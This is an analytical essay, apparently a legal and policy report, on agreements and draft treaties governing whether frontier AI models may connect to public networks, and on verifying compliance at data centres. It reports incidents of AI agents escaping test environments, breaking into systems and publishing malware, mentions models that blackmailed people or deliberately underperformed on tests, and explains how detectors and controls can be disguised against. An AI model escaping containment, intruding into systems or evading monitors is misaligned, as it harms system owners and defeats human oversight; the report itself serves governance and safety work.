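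Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The evidence for the meeting's best-known result is a television interview the next day, in which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered only major operations, which is a much smaller promise. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the Chinese version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That version does not mention the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*,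 notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to public statements by its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court did so because France had spoken clearly and meant to be bound. Bessent's remarks would probably fail that test, since they are a treasury secretary's loose summary of a conversation about military matters. In any case, they concern who decides to launch an attack, and a system can be online even if a human makes that decision.

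### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names several people who attended the meeting but did not sign, including the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

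The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the accord's text. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. The controls must monitor for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

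The accord comes closer to a rule on connection than any other text in this group. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the clause to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the clause describes them well. The agent that entered the Medicare portal used the server in a way nobody at OpenAI had intended. So did the model that asked an outside chatbot for help on September 20, when it was supposed to work offline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the clause matters because developers now connect frontier models to software tools and other systems instead of using them only to produce text.

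But the clause concerns how a model behaves once it has a connection. A developer may give its model full internet access and keep the promise, as long as the model goes only where the developer intended. The word "unintended" also makes the developer's wishes the test, even though the system's owner is the one harmed. If a company deliberately sent an agent to collect data from websites whose owners had forbidden it, the access would be intended. Arguably, "hack" covers such cases by itself, but that reading is more reasonable if the agent breaks through a security measure than if it merely ignores a notice.

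A smaller gap is that the controls apply "during training and deployment", while the July break-in happened during an evaluation, which is arguably neither. More careful drafting would have covered evaluations explicitly, though a company would look foolish relying on the omission after July.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reported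 that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Business Standard notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method.

The December statement also changed the wording slightly. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a version in which the controls should stop models from accessing systems in "unexpected" ways. The change may be careless, but read literally it weakens the promise, because a developer whose agents have escaped several times can no longer call the next escape unexpected.

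### The Paris Declaration

Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on November 9. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* gives an earlier count of six countries and ten companies, and notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Australia and Germany, which had backed the Call for Control, are not on the Dutch list either. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

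The declaration could not have been a treaty between all eighteen, because companies cannot conclude treaties. In 1952 the International Court of Justice refused to treat a contract between Iran and a British oil company as a treaty.

The text is carefully worded. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, for instance by abliteration, which edits the model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. On incidents, all signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for sharing information, but do not promise to strengthen them.

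The developers used the strong verb for shutdowns: they commit to having "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop any model they control, even one that is still in training or that only their own staff use. This is an advance on the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, which both largely exempt research before release. The July agents were working inside OpenAI before any release, a stage the Paris promise covers.

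A promise to be able to stop a model is very different from a promise to keep it offline. An offline model cannot reach a stranger's computer, whereas a shutdown begins only after a person or program notices a problem. The break-in at Australia's Medicare lasted about an hour, and on September 20 OpenAI's staff needed more than twice that long after the alert to stop a run by hand. At that speed, a shutdown would have come too late for Australia even if an alarm had gone off at the start, and nobody has reported that one did.

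Stopping the model also does not undo what it has done or erase data that has already been copied. When Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public registry, the software ran on other people's machines by itself, and switching off Claude would not have removed it.

The declaration does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism, who decides, or how fast it must work. A company could install an off switch, never use it, and still keep its promise. The phrase "within their control" also excludes every copy of an open-weight model that someone else has downloaded, which matters here because Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs both publish weights.

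The two promises could overlap in one way. The declaration gives restrictions, pauses and shutdowns as examples of what the mechanism might do, and cutting a model's network access is an obvious restriction. A developer could therefore meet the commitment with a switch that disconnects the model but leaves it running, though the choice would still be the developer's. If an agent is in the middle of an intrusion, this might be better than a shutdown because it would preserve the agent's state for investigators.

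The signatories also commit to comply strictly, throughout a model's life, with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. No standard for training models offline exists yet, but if the French or British authorities adopted one, the signatories would already have promised to follow it. The text leaves unclear which country's authorities are competent for an American company.

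A British foundation drafted the ten Dumfries House Principles, the most recent set of promises, after King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported on December 4 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed. The principles commit the companies to a "human-centred approach", a phrase too general to determine whether any particular system may go online.

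### Do such promises lead to law or replace it?

Promises of this kind have become law before. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding guidelines on telling other countries about radioactive releases. The Soviet Union was slow to admit the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a binding convention on early notification. Drawing on the guidelines saved them a great deal of time. On a smaller scale, a law California passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, much as the companies had promised to do in Seoul. The White House accord acknowledges that governments may later write its steps into law.

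A promise can also become legally enforceable without a new statute. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could punish companies that break their public commitments. American law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and a broken promise can be a deception. This would work better for some parts of the accord than for others, because anyone can check whether a company hired an auditor by December 31, but it would be hard to prove that its controls were not "robust". A foreign victim such as Australia would depend on the agency choosing to act.

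Non-binding standards are most likely to affect international law through due diligence, because they can help define how much care a state owes. If most leading developers had working shutdown mechanisms, a government that let a developer operate without them would find it harder to call its supervision reasonable. Technical standards could have a similar effect in trade law, because GATS directs its members to take account of international standards when they judge a country's rules for services. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Chinese institutions in particular have put effort into writing such standards at the ITU, where a new group is working on ways to verify the identity of AI agents.

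The opposite view is that the accord gives legislators a reason to wait, since companies can point to their auditors whenever someone proposes a law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes the accord to mean that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". There is a precedent for this view too, as seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023 and Congress has still not made them law.

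Companies can also choose which promises to make, a choice that a law would not give them. Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris, and Microsoft did the reverse. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in both cities, and no Chinese developer signed in either.

The second argument looks stronger for the United States at the moment, because Congress could pass a law on frontier models and the accord makes that less urgent. It is weaker for international law, because a promise can hardly displace a treaty that nobody was about to sign. According to Stokel-Walker, Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the ITU, said in July that binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the present political climate.

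A legislator would find little to copy in these texts on connecting models to public networks. If enacted word for word, the accord and the declaration would require companies to control where their models go and to be able to stop them, but a developer could still put any model on the internet. The minimum standards due on January 31 might go further. OpenAI could propose that the other five companies adopt its October policy on training.

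## Proposed treaties and what they would do about connection

Researchers and campaign groups have drafted treaties on advanced AI that go much further than anything governments or companies have promised, but no government has adopted any of them. Most would limit the computing power a developer may use to train a model, and would affect connection to public networks only indirectly.

### Caps on computing power

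The drafts count computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations by a computer chip. More capable models have generally taken more calculations to train, so drafters use the total as a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes two thresholds. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states would have to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, whether civilian or military. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security requirements and outside audits. The upper threshold is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in most or all domains, regardless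 of how much computing power they use. The parties would review the upper threshold at least once a year and negotiate to create an international agency that could adjust both thresholds.

Miotti's draft does not mention the internet. It comes closest in Article IV, which obliges each party to prepare and test emergency plans. A plan might, for example, withdraw access to a dangerous model's programming interface, the channel through which outside software uses the model. The American order of June 12 had this effect within hours. But the article requires only that governments be able to act, and each would decide for itself what counts as an emergency. The question of connection would hardly arise for frontier models, because possessing or using them would be banned.

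The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, has published two draft treaties that would leave existing models in use. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) revised it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both drafts would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² FLOP and these limits would need official approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

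To make these limits enforceable, both drafts require monitored facilities for any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s working at half their rated speed would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so nobody could secretly complete a large training run on unmonitored chips in a useful time. The limit on further training is easier to evade, since the same chips could perform 10²³ calculations in about five months.

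The two drafts differ most over who makes decisions. The earlier one creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15 states, which makes most decisions by majority. In the later one, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto a decision. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects which states hold power, and that an agreement is easier to adapt if fewer governments have to approve changes. In both drafts, the head of the technical staff may make urgent changes for 30 days, but only to the computing thresholds, the permitted size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, so this power does not extend to disconnecting a system.

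Article VII of *A Tentative Draft* comes closest to a network rule. It lets the agency limit bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass each second, between chips or between the chips and their data centre's network. Thousands of chips constantly exchange results during a large training run, while answering users requires much less communication. A low limit would therefore let a data centre run a model but not train one. The agency could impose other restrictions only to help verify the ban on training, so it could not take a model offline merely because the model was dangerous online.

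A bandwidth limit would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, because an intruder's commands are short pieces of text. It would be more useful against a model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer. One terabyte of model weights would take about five minutes to transfer at 25 gigabits per second, the speed that both MIRI drafts use to define a networked cluster, and about three months at one megabit per second.

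### Why the drafts limit training and not connection

Scher and colleagues want governments to halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system. They argue that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must control its use as well as its training, and that controls on use would be more invasive. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) takes a similar view, arguing that export controls and pre-release reviews fall far short because a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives without human control. Keeping such a system offline might not help much either, if it could persuade an employee to connect it.

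Training is also easier to check than connection, because a large run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies make. A connection may be a single cable or a changed setting, and someone who disconnects a system for an inspection can reconnect it in seconds.

The argument for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model was stronger in November 2025, when Scher and colleagues published their draft, than it is now. Persuasion quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. If that is accurate, a model that can do great harm through use alone already exists, and by the drafters' own reasoning its use should be controlled. They could reply that they want to prevent human extinction, not break-ins. But if governments adopted their agreement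 now, it would do little for victims like Hugging Face, because the models behind the 2026 incidents already exist and developers could keep running them with internet access.

A computing threshold also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, too few to require approval. The drafts therefore also restrict research into better training methods. MIRI's *Summary* calls the training limits alone a solid start, but adds that better algorithms and hardware keep making advanced AI easier to build. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

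Restricting AI research by treaty may also be unconstitutional in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, an official ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. Regulating connection instead would not remove the problem, because Mark and Scher also regard limits on releasing open models, or on access through a programming interface, as prior restraints. Requiring developers to seal their test environments would be easier to defend, since a private test communicates nothing to the public.

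Other critics object on strategic grounds. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the premise that AI can greatly increase a state's power. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American lead among the drawbacks of their own plan. A rule on connection during training and testing would restrict both countries less, because each could keep improving its models. For the same reason, it would not satisfy anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence altogether.

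The physicist Steven Koonin (2026) argues that verification makes controlling frontier development fundamentally different from controlling earlier dual-use technologies. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, also acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. Koonin considers domestic regulation of AI applications broadly feasible, and a public agent service is one such application. A sealed test is part of frontier development, so his objection about verification applies to it in full.

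### Drafts that leave the limits for later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group, published the first version of its Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. States including the United States and China would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. A longer version by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten (2025) would require audits of developers' models, information security and management above a set computing threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

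This treaty would not regulate connection directly, but its information security audits could help. These audits mainly protect a model's weights from theft, but an auditor looking for ways into a laboratory's network would probably also find ways out. The treaty's weakness is its trigger, because an institute could classify the same incident in different ways. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May without the company's permission, an institute might have called it a loss of control or a minor security fault. A government proud of its AI companies would have a reason to prefer the second description.

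In 2024 four researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges, separate from the Council of Europe's AI convention. States would first agree on broad aims, such as sharing AI's benefits and reducing its global risks, and then add detailed protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a general convention in 1985 and binding limits on chemicals two years later. The same method was much slower for climate change, where the first binding targets took effect 13 years after governments adopted the climate convention. Without a protocol on connection, the CIGI convention would leave each government free to decide what its developers put online.

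Two law professors, Martin and Kelly (2026), made a more recent proposal in November 2026. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China, whereas many people think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If Martin and Kelly are right, neither government has to sacrifice its own interests, and the main obstacle is doubt about whether the other will keep its word. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* addresses that doubt by arguing that states can constrain both development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

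A rule on connection would fit that approach fairly well. An independent auditor could examine a test environment's connections to outside networks, and a developer could report each one it opened. Because the approach covers deployment as well as development, the rule could also apply to a public agent service. An auditor could review a decision to publish a model's weights, but not what other people later did with their copies.

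### Red lines on what AI systems may do

Some scientists would rather forbid particular behaviour than limit training. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed prohibiting AI systems from copying themselves or breaking into other computers. He argues that developers should not deploy a system unless they can show that it will respect these limits. Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 endorsed similar red lines. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so by early December.

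The Beijing wording would probably not cover the Medicare break-in, because the harm was small, and it would not cover an agent that merely reached the internet. Russell's wording is stricter because it forbids any break-in. Both red lines concern what a system does, or could do, once connected, so a browsing agent that stays on public pages would remain lawful. That is an advantage over a ban on connection, which would stop harmless agents along with dangerous ones. But a red line on behaviour prevents harm only if someone can show beforehand that the system will comply with it, and nobody can reliably show this for frontier models.

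ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti founded, went further in a 2024 plan that would prohibit AI systems capable of breaking out of their environment. This is the red line that best fits the July incident, but it is difficult to apply because a model's ability to break out also depends on how secure the environment is. The model that got through OpenAI's package service might have stayed inside an environment with no outside connection. Regulators would need to test every model in a standard environment, and a developer could still run an approved model in a less secure one.

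### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building legal limits into AI agents. An agent would follow its instructions but refuse any that would breach a designated treaty. States might, for example, agree to limit agents' ability or tendency to infiltrate important national data networks. The article argues that such agents could reduce the need for intrusive inspections, which often lead governments to reject arms control because inspectors might see their secrets.

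The proposal responds to the danger of AI "henchmen", which the article describes as agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to the law. Unlike human officials, they have no conscience, no fear of prosecution and little reason to leak to the press. If such an agent broke into a foreign ministry, the other government could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the break-in. Even a government that meant to keep its promises would have trouble proving its good faith.

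But the article covers only agents that states deploy. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, so the proposal would not have covered any of their agents in 2026. A treaty could also oblige governments to require companies to deploy treaty-following agents, but governments would then have to check far more systems.

The idea also assumes that agents can interpret a treaty about as well as a competent lawyer. To help them, the article considers using either the ordinary rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties or special rules and a body to settle disputes. Agents must also obey the treaty reliably, even if an attacker tries to hijack them. The article cites tests in which leading models blackmailed people or leaked information despite direct orders not to. Other governments also need some way to confirm that an agent has the promised design, because otherwise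 the commitment gives them no more assurance than an ordinary promise.

A treaty-following agent must also know what it is doing. In Anthropic's tests, even a perfectly obedient one would have had no reason to refuse while it believed its target was fictional. A sealed environment would have prevented the intrusions, whatever the models believed.

*Treaty-Following AI* also addresses responsibility for an AI agent's mistakes. It argues that the agent's actions should count as those of the state that deploys it, under an updated reading of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. The current text fits AI agents badly, so this change would help victims. The paper considers it desirable but not essential.

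### How the drafts handle three cases

The table shows how the proposals would apply to a model that reaches the internet during a test, a public service whose agents act on websites, and the publication of a model's weights.

| Proposal | Model under test reaches the internet | Public agent service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No lawful test above 10²⁴ FLOP; below that, national safeguards apply | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP; states must be able to withdraw access | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP as a transfer |
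| *A Tentative Draft* | Agency may pause a monitored training run, but not a test of a finished model | Allowed for existing models | No ban on publishing existing models |
| Scher and colleagues | Limits apply to training, not to tests of existing models | Allowed for existing models | Prevents large new models, not the use of existing ones |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits might find the gap; institutes may pause development | Oversight mainly before release | Oversight mainly before release |
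| CIGI framework convention | No limit without a protocol | No limit without a protocol | No limit without a protocol |
| Beijing red lines | Forbids the ability to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks, not the connection | Allowed if the system lacks the forbidden abilities | Forbidden if the model has the forbidden abilities |
| *Treaty-Following AI* | Private developers not covered | Covered only if a state deploys the agents | Users could remove the safeguard from private copies |

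*A Tentative Draft* would let the agency pause a training run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. The agency could have used this power in May, when an agent got online while OpenAI was training its research models, if the run had been small enough to be lawful in the first place. When the agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI was testing what its models could do. The power would not have applied then, because a test does not change a model's weights and so is not a training run under the draft.

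Most of the drafts would allow the public agent service. This seems right as a starting point, since governments can use less restrictive measures than a ban. But Miotti's cap would end any service that used a frontier model, even if its agents behaved well.

Miotti's draft is also the only one that clearly forbids publishing the weights of a large model, since it bans transfer. It bans possession too, so people would have to delete copies they already had. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took four to five times the permitted amount of computing, by the estimates Scher and colleagues use.

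A ban on open weights would deprive businesses of models they rely on. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many models. Hugging Face also relied on a Chinese model to defend itself in July. But MacCarthy reported that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed, out of fear that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. If both governments keep their best models closed for their own reasons, they would give up less by agreeing to a treaty on this point.

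### What a clause on connection must define

A clause on connection would have to specify which models it covers. It would be safer to cover every model above a computing threshold automatically, and exempt a model only after it has passed tests offline, than to wait for proof that a model is dangerous. Waiting would not work because the tests that provide the proof can themselves go wrong, as happened in July. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would be convenient because regulators already use it.

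If training keeps becoming three times more efficient each year, a model trained with about 10²⁴ calculations two years from now would match one trained with 10²⁵ today. A technical body would therefore need the power to lower the threshold. The clause should also cover smaller models that developers train on a covered model's answers. The offline tests could also miss some of a model's abilities, because a model that detects a test may deliberately underperform.

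A treaty should forbid more than "internet access". A clause could forbid any arrangement that lets a covered model exchange data with a public network during training and testing, whether directly or through another system. The words "through another system" would cover the package service that the July agents exploited. Developers could bring in software on physical media or through a device that passes data in only one direction. They would also have to keep logs inside the sealed environment, since a model could get out through a logging link.

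Drafters would also have to decide how to treat accidents such as the configuration error in Anthropic's tests. If every accidental link were a violation, developers would have a reason to hide their mistakes. The clause could instead require an independent check before each series of tests and make skipping the check a violation. A developer that had done the check and still found an open connection would have to stop the test and report the connection at once, and would break the rule only if it failed to do so.

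The most important exception would be for public services. A developer could put a covered model online after a safety review, perhaps at first allowing it to read web pages but not submit data. A second exception could allow tests on outside systems with their owners' consent, and a third could give defenders quick access to capable models during an attack.

Governments would almost certainly demand an exception for national security. An exception as broad as the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention would cover intelligence agencies' hacking tests, which are among the most dangerous. A narrower exception could let armed forces and intelligence agencies use models online in actual operations but require them to keep their tests off public networks. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite, takes the opposite approach, prohibiting the use and transfer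 of such weapons but not their testing. States might accept the narrower exception because an agent that escapes from a secret test could expose the secret or start an unintended crisis.

The clause would bind states, but it would also need to specify which companies they must hold responsible. The simplest rule is to make the developer responsible for a test even if an outside firm supplies the environment, as Irregular did for Anthropic. For a public service, the developer should be responsible for the agent's safeguards and the customer for any break-in they deliberately order. For open weights, drafters could treat publication as connection, but that would in effect ban open-weight frontier models and bring back the constitutional objection. It would be more honest to cover open weights in a separate article, so that states could accept the testing rule without it.

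Finally, the clause would have to say which government must act. If only the developer's home state had a duty, a company could move its testing to a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty. If only the state with the data centre had a duty, the company could rent computers in a country outside the treaty. Binding both states would leave fewer gaps, but each might then wait for the other to act.

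## Checking a declared data centre

Governments that agreed to such a clause would want evidence that a covered model had no forbidden connection. The company's word would not be enough, since a company can be wrong in good faith, as Anthropic was when it believed its test environments were offline. Checking is easiest at a declared data centre, where the operator has reported the location, equipment and work to inspectors. Inspectors would have to find out which model runs on which machines, which links leave the site, what passes over the links that the treaty allows, and whether anyone has copied the weights elsewhere. Missing one of these can make the other checks worthless, because sealing a building achieves little if another copy of the model is running next door.

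Two studies describe most of the available methods. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if either might use the full resources of a state to cheat. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the American think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) sorted the methods into six layers. In principle, states could check compliance with any one layer alone, so they could use several in case one failed.

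| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions built into AI chips | The chip's own log of the models, code and data it uses | Signed certificates of what the chip did | Weights, code and data, if the chip's security fails | Limited versions exist, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | A sample of the data that chips or servers exchange | A match or mismatch with the declared work | Anything that crosses the wire, unless the device is secure | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
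| Analogue sensors, combined with recomputing a sample of work | Power use and similar readings; declared models, code and data | Signs of undeclared work; whether declared results are reproducible | Little from the readings, a great deal from the recomputing | Unsolved technical problems; needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Leads to investigate | Whatever staff know, unless the rules limit what they may report | Usable with little preparation, but of uncertain effect |
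| Staff interviews | Answers to inspectors' questions | Admissions or inconsistencies | Whatever staff reveal | Usable with little preparation, but of uncertain effect |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Assessments that other states can hardly check | Potentially anything, without the operator's consent | Already in use, but of uncertain effect |

Both studies address larger violations than a stray internet connection. Baker and colleagues deal with work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and they do not promise to cover a company's general cybersecurity. A forbidden connection may be a single wrong setting, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal finished in about an hour. Baker and colleagues think chip functions and network taps might still show that a model stays contained and that all its uses are known. They are doubtful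 about sensors, because a small job could fall within the margin of error, and about methods that rely on staff, because only a few people need to know about one.

### Which model runs on which machines

A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software. That software could log the chip's work and sign the log with a secret key inside the chip. Inspectors would then have a certificate showing, for example, that a particular model produced a particular answer. Confidential Computing, a related feature, runs an agreed program on encrypted data from two parties without revealing either party's data to the other. Inspectors could use it to test a model without being able to copy the model, and the company could not read the test questions in advance. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software.

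However, inspectors must trust the chip. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in such security features from Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion, so this layer may have to wait for a new generation of chips.

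Cryptography may provide a way to identify a model without trusting the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced an answer. The company running the model publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, then attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

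Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a single H100 chip handles about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second. An ordinary processor takes about 20 seconds to check the proof for a 1,024-token request. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At its stated speed, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

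That is a big improvement, but FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally and cannot yet handle more than 1,024 tokens at once. An agent that works for an hour needs far more than that. Infobae reports that Anthropic sees a possible use for regulators who want companies to serve only approved models. Proofs for a random sample of short answers might be enough for that. But a proof does not show where an answer went or rule out another model running on the next machine.

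Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen segments of the declared training or use on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the results match. This requires the weights, code and data, so it would expose a company's most valuable secrets if the computers were not secure. In the arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and guard the computers, while the company controls the building around them and limits what leaves it, in some cases to a pass or fail result. Scher and Thiergart say such shared infrastructure would be hard to achieve.

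None of this reveals work that the operator has not declared. The sensors are meant to detect that work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The test treated answering requests and standing idle as permitted, and training a model as forbidden. The detection program learned only from recordings of permitted activity and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In recordings from a single test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds.

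Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying work by its power use would be difficult if a determined state tried to hide it, but thought it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Kimpson's results make the method look more promising, but the test used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, tiny by current standards, and Kimpson did not try an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also needs an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. If the recording is faulty, the monitor can miss training without any outward sign, although inspectors can expose some faults by running known training and checking whether the alarm goes off. Kimpson also summarises two other tests from 2026, in which programs that had learned from examples of training recognised it with 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell to 43% against one unfamiliar disguise.

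False alarms would also have to become much rarer. Kimpson's monitor raised one during 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for simultaneous alarms from many chips, since large training runs use thousands of chips together.

A power meter cannot show whether a machine is online, but it could help enforce a rule like OpenAI's October policy on training. Inspectors could let a data centre stay connected on the condition that it did no training, and use meters to check. They could not use meters to tell an evaluation like the one in July from ordinary use.

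### Which links leave the site

The simplest way to find a data centre's network links is to inspect it in person. Scher and Thiergart say governments could begin physical inspections immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in. Under their proposal, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. On the same visit, inspectors could also list the links by following the cables, comparing them with the operator's network plan, and looking for wireless equipment. The operator would have to reveal the layout and capacity of its network, which would be useful to an attacker, but it could keep its weights and training methods secret.

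Inspectors who only traced cables would probably not have prevented any of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI had deliberately built the link for software packages, and the link in Anthropic's tests was open because of a configuration error. Inspectors would also have to examine settings and try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. At Anthropic, trying to load any public web page would have exposed the error within seconds. At OpenAI, the page would probably not have loaded in early July, because the environment gave no general internet access until the agents obtained it through the package service. A page that fails to load therefore shows only that the most obvious route is closed.

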